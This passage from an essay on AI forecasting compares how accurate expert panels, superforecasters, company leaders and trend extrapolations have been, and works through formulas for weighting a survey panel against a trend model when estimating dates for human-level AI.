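These forecasts were good. On average, the ranges contained the result about 81% of the time, almost exactly the intended rate, though fewer than half of the respondents gave valid ranges. Some respondents underestimated Cybench because they expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous. They overestimated SWE-bench Verified for sensible reasons, such as the effort laboratories were putting into it.

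The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath involved some luck. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% while people were still answering. Forecasts from before its release were about 30% too low and later ones were about 10% too high, so the errors partly cancelled.

Still, the AI Digest respondents did better on FrontierMath than LEAP's hand-picked panel did later. In the summer of 2025, Todd's LEAP forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 was higher than most of the panel's. The AI Digest median had already been 40% by the end of 2025. The difference may be partly due to the starting figures, since the AI Digest survey used OpenAI's own result for o3, while Epoch AI's test of the same model gave about 19%. But an experienced panel, answering later, should have been able to allow for that.

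The respondents were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, a 65% chance that it would raise its autonomy rating, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The respondents also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% confidence ranges contained it. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

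The respondents predicted test scores much better than the effects of AI on business and politics, partly because benchmarks provide regular data to extrapolate from. But anyone forecasting HLMI has to connect test scores with the ability to do real work, and a good record of predicting benchmark scores doesn't show that a person can do this.

### Todd's ranking

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He ranks superforecasters and the public last, because they underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were the only group that mostly overestimated progress, and their error was small. As a rule of thumb, he says, anyone would have done pretty well by assuming that events the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

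Much of this agrees with the XPT, and Todd reports his own mistakes, including the 7% chance he gave that AI would solve an important unsolved mathematical problem by December 2027. But he is a LEAP panelist who chose which forecasts to discuss and included his own, under a heading that calls them better than most. Of the five LEAP forecasts he counts, three fell within his stated ranges and two were much too slow. His record is respectable but too short to distinguish him from a forecaster who is just more bullish than most of the panel.

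The weakest part of his ranking is that it puts company leaders first. LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered the same questions, which the organisers chose in advance, while company leaders chose what to predict and when to say it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard of 11 prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026, counting four as misses and one, the Olympiad gold medal, as a hit. The misses included predictions from company leaders that AI would write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents, or become smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

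The Ledger and Todd can both be right, because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd's rule counts it as a near success. The Ledger also collects predictions that drew attention, which are likely to be extreme. Neither comparison shows how the leaders would have done if they had been required to answer every LEAP question.

Todd's low opinion of superforecasters also fits the earlier surveys better than the recent ones. By spring 2026, superforecasters predicted that the time horizon would grow at least as fast as the experts did, and they expected AGI slightly sooner. They did underestimate revenue, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd predicted $225 billion for the leading companies and now thinks this may be too high.

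He considers *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, one of the most accurate forecasts. Overall, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, but it underestimated earnings. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

### Trend lines as competition

A panel's knowledge adds little if simple extrapolation forecasts just as well. In the XPT, individual forecasters beat neither a prediction of no change nor an extension of the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts did about one standard deviation better than a typical individual. That may have been enough to beat the prediction of no change, but it did not beat the extended trend.

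The simple procedures had an advantage because many of the 38 questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On MATH, predicting no change would have been very inaccurate.

The time-horizon forecasts make a better test, because the quantity was growing quickly. The record was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, and the end of the year was 8.4 months away. With a doubling time of d months, the forecast for the end of the year is

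1.5 × 2^(8.4 / d)

The experts' 3.4 hours corresponds to a doubling time of about seven months. Kokotajlo's estimate of four months, also from April, gives 6.4 hours. Todd predicted six hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

The experts' other answer is harder to reconcile with any trend. The horizon would have to double only once in about three years to go from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030. The medians may come from different people, but the panel seems to have expected a sharp slowdown just as the horizon was doubling within weeks. Experts can have good reasons to expect a trend to break, but anyone who relies on their forecast should find out what those reasons were.

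Extrapolating a straight line also worked well on ForecastBench. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model it had tested. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the Institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably done so, a few months earlier than projected. The superforecasters' median forecast for when AI would beat them was 2028 and the experts' was 2030, though matching superforecasters is easier than beating them.

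Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in 2024, so improving machines are being compared with an old human result on different questions. Some superforecasters on LEAP had raised similar objections in February. They expected AI to pass the mark early partly because the test includes many questions about weather, sport and finance, where machines have better access to data, and because enough attempts will eventually produce a lucky score. The company has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. The straight line predicted the benchmark well, but that isn't quite the same as predicting when machines will forecast as well as people.

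Trend extrapolation also requires judgment, so two people extending the same data can disagree by years. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also overlooked that on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%.

Sometimes forecasters underestimate the trend. Many AI Digest respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8 times. Even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, tripling would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which was too low.

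### How a fast period rewards optimists

Suppose that one group predicts a value f for some measure of progress, and a more cautious group predicts a lower value s. If the result is x, the optimistic group is closer whenever

x > (f + s) / 2

For carbon capture, the midpoint between the two XPT groups' forecasts was 0.46 million tonnes. The result was 0.01 million, so the cautious group was closer. The optimistic group was closer on the AI benchmarks, where results were high. Each group could have been closer just by tending to forecast low or high, without knowing anything about the particular question.

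A run of wins is weaker evidence of skill when the questions are related. If two equally skilled groups answer ten unrelated questions, the group more optimistic about AI will win all ten about once in a thousand times. If all ten questions depend on whether the next generation of models is good, that group will win all ten about half the time. The XPT's four AI questions and LEAP's questions about mathematics and programming are much closer to the second case, because anyone who expected language models to keep getting better at problems with checkable answers would do well on all of them.

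The experts' advantage in the XPT seems to come from expecting faster progress in general. They gave each of the four AI results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but those numbers show no sign that they knew which test AI would master next. Someone who had confidently predicted rapid progress on everything would have scored better than both groups.

But the experts may have expected fast progress because of their expertise. A researcher who had seen performance improve steadily with more computing had a good reason to predict higher scores in 2022. She should get credit for that judgement, but only once, because the same reason applied to all four questions.

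To tell whether a group knows more or just expects faster or slower progress in general, judges need questions on which progress was slow as well as questions on which it was fast. A knowledgeable group would give higher probabilities to the things that happened than to the things that didn't. Questions about measures other than benchmarks are a start. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but not on other measures of AI. A group that was merely more optimistic could have done better on the benchmark questions and worse on the rest.

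Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people built excellent forecasting records by taking steadily rising graphs seriously when others thought the implications absurd. The same people have a worse record on politics, economics and culture, which now have more influence on what happens with AI. Nardo's example is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions mostly came true while its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. A good record of forecasting mathematics benchmarks is also weak evidence that someone can predict how fast robots will improve, which matters for HLMI too.

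The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83. Otherwise, both will score below 0.01.

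## Turn the findings into a weight

Anyone who uses a forecast before the XPT's 2030 questions resolve must choose its weight without those results. To calculate it, they need the panel's date for a milestone, another source's date for the same milestone, a rough size for the error in each, and a judgement about how much of the error the two share, but the number of people on the panel hardly matters.

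### Why 2,778 people can be worth ten

Each respondent's error has two parts. Personal error comes from things like misreading the question or being optimistic by temperament. Shared error arises because everyone on the panel read the same papers, saw the same products and answered the same wording. Averaging the answers mostly cancels the personal errors, since some people guess too early and others too late, but it doesn't cancel the shared error, however many people take part.

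Let σ² be the variance of one person's error (its average square) and r the correlation between two people's errors, which here equals the fraction of the variance that they share. The error of an average of n people has the variance

r × σ² + (1 − r) × σ² / n

An average of m people with completely independent errors has the variance σ² / m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent people the panel is worth, by the same formula as for related milestones:

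m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With ESPAI's 2,778 respondents and r = 0.1, m is 2,778 / 278.7, or about 10. Only 1,714 of them answered the HLMI question, but using that number instead barely changes m, because m is already close to its upper limit of 1 / r, which is 10.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people are worth | 100 people are worth | 2,778 people are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 2,778 |
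| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

At r = 0.1, doubling ESPAI's panel would add the equivalent of less than 0.02 independent forecasters. A second panel of 100 people whose errors were uncorrelated with the first panel's would add the equivalent of nine independent forecasters.

Nobody knows r for ESPAI, and it can't be estimated from the spread of the answers, because a shared error moves every answer in the same direction and leaves the differences between them unchanged. Comparing rounds gives a hint. In late 2023, the 2022 panel's date for HLMI was 37 years away and the new panel's was 24. Whenever HLMI arrives, at least one of those waits will have been wrong by a factor of 1.24 or more, the square root of 37/24. Averages of hundreds of independent errors would very rarely be that far apart, so a good part of the error must be shared.

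### Weigh the panel against a trend

Suppose a panel says HLMI is 24 years away, as ESPAI's did in 2023, and extrapolating a trend gives eight. Measuring the errors of the two forecasts as ratios makes sense, because forecasting eight years when the wait is 16 is about as bad as forecasting 24 when it is 48. In natural logarithms, both errors are ln 2, or about 0.7.

Suppose the panel's typical error is P = 1.0 and the trend model's is T = 0.7. An error of 1.0 is a factor of about 2.7, so the panel's forecast would mean roughly a two-in-three chance that HLMI is between 9 and 65 years away. The trend model's corresponding range is 4 to 16 years.

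If the panel gets the weight w and the errors are independent, the combined forecast has the error variance w²P² + (1 − w)²T². This is smallest when each source has a weight in inverse proportion to its own error variance:

w = (1 / P²) / (1 / P² + 1 / T²)

Here w = 1 / (1 + 2.04), or about 0.33. The panel gets a third of the weight, and the combined forecast is

24^0.33 × 8^0.67 ≈ 11.5 years

Averaging the years directly with the same weights would give 13.3 years, because the larger number counts for more on an ordinary scale. The combined forecast has a typical error of 0.57, which gives a range of 6.5 to 20 years.

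The 24 years ran from 2023, so a calculation done at the end of 2026 should use about 20, which gives 10.8 years if the trend model's forecast is still eight. Both sources also have to forecast the same milestone, and most trend models cover only mental work. The worst mistake is to take P from the survey's confidence interval, which leaves out all the shared error. If that interval implied an error of 0.05, the panel would get 99.5% of the weight.

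We can check whether the assumed errors are plausible by looking at the gap between the two forecasts. With errors of 1.0 and 0.7, the forecasts should typically differ by about √(1.0² + 0.7²) = 1.2 on the log scale, and they differ by ln 3 = 1.1. If we had assumed an error of 0.3 for each, the gap would be 2.6 times the expected size, which would suggest that at least one source is less accurate than assumed.

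### Where the sizes of the errors come from

The errors of 1.0 and 0.7 are illustrative, but the framing gaps and past misses suggest a plausible range.

When two measurements of the same thing have independent errors of size s, they typically differ by about s × √2. ESPAI's waits of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation of labour differ by 1.35 on the log scale, so s is about 0.96. The two question formats gave answers of 17 and 34 years, which differ by 0.69, so the error for each format is about 0.49. The published date averages the formats, which reduces that error to 0.35. The combined error is √(0.96² + 0.35²), or about 1.0. This could be too high, since the two milestones aren't quite the same event, or too low, since any mistake common to both wordings doesn't show up in the difference between their answers.

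Past milestones give a somewhat smaller figure. Twelve of the 2016 milestones have a reasonably clear arrival date, and the panel's typical error on them (the root mean square) was about 0.7. But that figure excludes the tasks that machines hadn't yet done when judges checked, and most of the forecasts were for about a decade or less. The 2024 panel's forecast for a famous open problem in mathematics was wrong by a factor of 17, or 2.8 on the log scale.

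Trend models have missed too. Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) introduced the most influential one, biological anchors. It uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI system, then estimates when somebody could afford that much. Its median date was 2052, according to Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits the model with foreseeing the present boom but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. If transformative AI arrives in 2036, the model's predicted wait of 32 years will have been twice the true one, an error of 0.7. If it arrives in 2030, the error will have been 1.2.

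The result depends on these choices more than on anything in a survey's methods section.

| Panel's error | Trend model's error | Panel's weight | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 14% | 9.3 years |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 18% | 9.7 years |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 33% | 11.5 years |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 13.9 years |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 67% | 16.7 years |

A reader who can't decide between two rows should report both forecasts.

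### When both sources rest on the same data

The formula for w assumes that the panel's mistakes have nothing to do with the trend model's. If the panelists have looked at the same graph, part of what they say is the trend again. With a correlation of c between the two errors, the best weight for the panel becomes

w = (T² − c × P × T) / (P² + T² − 2 × c × P × T)

With c = 0.5, the panel's weight falls from 33% to 18% and the combined forecast falls from 11.5 years to 9.7. The combined error is 0.68, compared with 0.7 for the trend model alone, so the panel barely improves the forecast. At c = 0.7 the panel's weight is zero. Above 0.7 the formula gives a negative weight, which would be right if the numbers were exact, but nobody knows c well enough to rely on that, so zero is more sensible.

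Considering what the panelists could have known helps us estimate c. ESPAI's 2023 respondents answered well before METR published its time-horizon trend in 2025, so they can't have copied it, though they may have relied on the same assumption that progress would continue. In spring 2026, LEAP's panelists were forecasting the time horizon itself.

If a panel has clearly studied the trend and expects a slowdown because power stations take years to build, a reader can check that claim with energy analysts and adjust the trend directly. If the members give no reason, the reader is safer treating the panel and the trend as one source and dividing a single weight between them.

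*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. It also says that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and computing models all show it. The warning weakens that argument, because people revised all three after seeing the same results from ChatGPT.

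### Weighting experts by test questions

So far the whole panel has had a single weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts individually, which risk analysts have applied to nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. The analyst adds test questions whose answers she knows, or soon will, and the experts don't. For each question, the experts each give a low figure that they think the truth has a 5% chance of being below, a middle figure that it has a 50% chance of being below, and a high figure that it has a 5% chance of being above. Over many questions, the truth should fall into the four resulting ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

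Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from those percentages by chance. A separate information score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but it is zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off.

Suppose Dora and Emil each answer ten test questions. The true value falls outside Dora's range twice, once above and once below, and the other eight split evenly around her middle figures. Her calibration score is 0.83. Emil gives narrower ranges and misses five times, with three answers too low and two too high. His calibration score is 0.014. Even if his information score is twice hers, he gets about 3% of their combined weight.

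The method works when the test questions require the same knowledge as the real question. You can test a volcanologist on past eruptions and an AI researcher on next year's benchmark scores. But no test question resembles "When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people?", because nothing like that has happened yet. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her election record is no reason to believe her. In the XPT, too, accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk.

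Forecasts of very small probabilities are even harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this cautious forecaster gives the wrong probability for only one event in a hundred, and her average Brier score is worse by about a third of a millionth of a point. A judge would need roughly a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster come out ahead.

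For HLMI, a partial solution is to divide the question into parts and test people on the parts that have answers, such as spending on chips, time horizons, robots' performance and companies' revenue. An expert could then get a high weight on one part and a low weight on another. But the most uncertain part, how much more computing HLMI needs, has no test question. For that part, it seems best to use the tests only to remove badly overconfident people, and then weight everyone else equally.

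*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that there is no empirical basis for deciding between AI researchers and superforecasters on AGI. That is right about AGI itself. There is now some evidence on benchmarks, but it favoured the researchers in 2022 and shows little difference between the two groups in 2026.

### Weights that analysts have used

Published forecasts of AI give surveys of researchers little weight. Cotra gave them none in her model's estimate of how much computing is needed. She put 90% of the weight on hypotheses based on biology and 10% on the possibility that they were all too low, and warned that her numbers were still changing. Even without the survey, her model's median of 2052 was only about eight years earlier than ESPAI's dates at the time.

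Holden Karnofsky compared several forecasts in *AI Timelines* (2021) before giving his own. He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, which had produced many of the reports he used, including Cotra's. The "prior" in the table is based only on how long people have tried to build transformative AI, how much they have invested, and their lack of success so far.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
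|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Prior from the history of AI | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own forecast | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

Karnofsky doesn't state his weights, but his figure for 2100 is lower than both the survey's and the model's, so something else must have lowered it. If he weighted the survey and the model equally, putting about 15% of the total weight on the prior would give 67%. The survey and the model nearly agree for 2060, so we can't tell from his figure for that year which he trusted more.

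He noted that researchers' forecasts were close to his own but saw signs that they hadn't thought very hard about the question. He also objected to relying only on these forecasts, which he compared to asking solar panel or oil drilling companies to forecast climate change. Such companies know part of the answer, but building a technology is different from forecasting its effects.

Epoch AI published numerical weights for five judgement-based forecasts. Eight of its staff rated how likely each forecast was to be well calibrated, and Epoch averaged their ratings. The forecast from Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions, received the highest weight.

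| Forecast | Median date | Average weight | Lowest and highest individual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 2043 | 40% | 24% to 55% |
| Metaculus | 2039 | 23% | 14% to 40% |
| Cotra's personal forecast of 2022 | 2040 | 17% | 5% to 47% |
| Karnofsky | 2060 | 12% | 2% to 25% |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2059 | 8% | 1% to 18% |

The 738 researchers got a fifth as much weight as a team from which eight people had submitted forecasts. The staff knew and trusted the records of Samotsvety and Metaculus, and some had doubts about the survey's method. The effective-number formula makes the low weight more reasonable, because at r = 0.1 the 738 researchers count as about ten independent people.

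The ESPAI survey made little difference to the combined forecast. Epoch AI's weighted average of the odds gave a 57% chance of transformative or general AI by 2050. Leaving ESPAI out raises this to 59%, and weighting all five forecasts equally lowers it to about 53%. Epoch AI gave the survey little weight and got a combined median of 2045. By October 2023, ESPAI's own date had moved most of the way there, to 2047. This mildly supports the low weight, but it shows only that the researchers came to agree with the other forecasters, who may all be wrong.

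The five forecasts weren't independent either. Karnofsky had used Cotra's model, and staff who trusted the model also tended to trust her personal forecast. Epoch AI kept explicit models separate from personal judgements because the people making the judgements may already have taken the models into account. The models had a combined median of 2089, so averaging the two groups would have moved the date by years.

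*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from April 2026, gives no numerical weights, but it rates the robustness of six kinds of evidence. Trends in computing, investment and the movement of forecasts towards earlier dates rate "high", the continuation of scaling laws rates "medium", and specific dates and economic forecasts rate "low". These ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not its past accuracy. RAND's researchers, who disclose that language models drafted most of the text, advise decision-makers not to average forecasts as if each were a separate observation. They suggest asking what picture of technological change each date is based on, then testing a plan against several of those pictures.

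That is good advice for a government planning for many possible futures, but a ministry with money for one programme still has to decide which futures to give more weight.

### Whether policymakers should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a state needs reasons it can explain before it limits people's freedom, for example by restricting the release of open AI models. A forecaster could justify a probability with records of similar past events, as car insurers do, or with a reliable theory. Scientists have both for asteroid impacts, because they can count small impacts and use physics to estimate the frequency and effects of large ones. Since neither exists for extinction by AI, the probabilities are only personal judgements.

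Those judgements differ widely. In the XPT, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said close to zero. Pooling the forecasts doesn't help if most forecasters have the same biases. Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' numbers. They are more favourable to forecasts of milestones and economic effects, where forecasters' skill can be checked against events.

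Katja Grace answers this kind of criticism in the AI Impacts FAQ. She argues that every policy already rests on guesses about the future, because a government that speeds up a technology or regulates it carefully is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. Without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She also thinks the survey refutes the claim, which used to reassure the public, that nobody who works in AI is worried about it. But she doesn't consider the forecasts highly reliable, and would rather they led to urgent, more careful analysis than to governments acting on the exact numbers.

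The two sides agree that the numbers are rough but differ over what a government should do without better ones. Grace is right that refusing to use a probability doesn't avoid a guess. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly pointed out that their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is also a judgement about an unprecedented event. But Grace doesn't test her claim that many people's guesses are often better than an official's, and asking many people helps little if they share most of their error.

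Often the decision will be the same whichever source is right. In the worked example, the chance of HLMI within ten years is about 19% according to the panel, 62% according to the trend model and 40% when the two are combined (assuming bell-shaped errors on the log scale). Suppose a retraining programme costs £1 million and saves £10 million if HLMI arrives in that time. It is worth paying for at any chance above 10%, so the weight doesn't affect the decision. If it saves only £2 million, the chance has to be above 50%, so the decision depends on the weight.

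Plausible estimates of the probability of extinction differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so a decision threshold will often fall between them. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest for extinction forecasts. It is much weaker for forecast dates used in ordinary decisions about training, research or computer security.

### Suggested weights

The weights below are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measurements. Each is the w that a panel of computer scientists should get against the best other evidence on the same question. Researchers know most about near-term capability, but their weight there is modest because measured trends are also strong evidence, and recent panels have tended to expect less progress than the trends implied. Where no such trend exists, the same panel deserves a w of about one half.

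| Use of the forecast | Panel's weight | What should get the rest | When to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability in the next one to three years | 20–30% with a measured trend, about 50% without one | Extrapolated trends and the latest superforecasts | Raise it if panelists give a checkable reason for the trend to break |
| Dates for HLMI and other milestones more than ten years away | 15–35% | Trend models and forecasters from other fields | Use the low end if the panel and the model rely on the same data |
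| Effects on jobs, growth and politics | 10–20% | Economists, historians of technology and data on adoption | Raise it if the answer depends mainly on what machines will be able to do |
| Evidence of what the field believes | 80–90% for a survey like ESPAI | Smaller polls, open letters and researchers quoted in the press | Lower it sharply if the organisers did not study the people who failed to answer |
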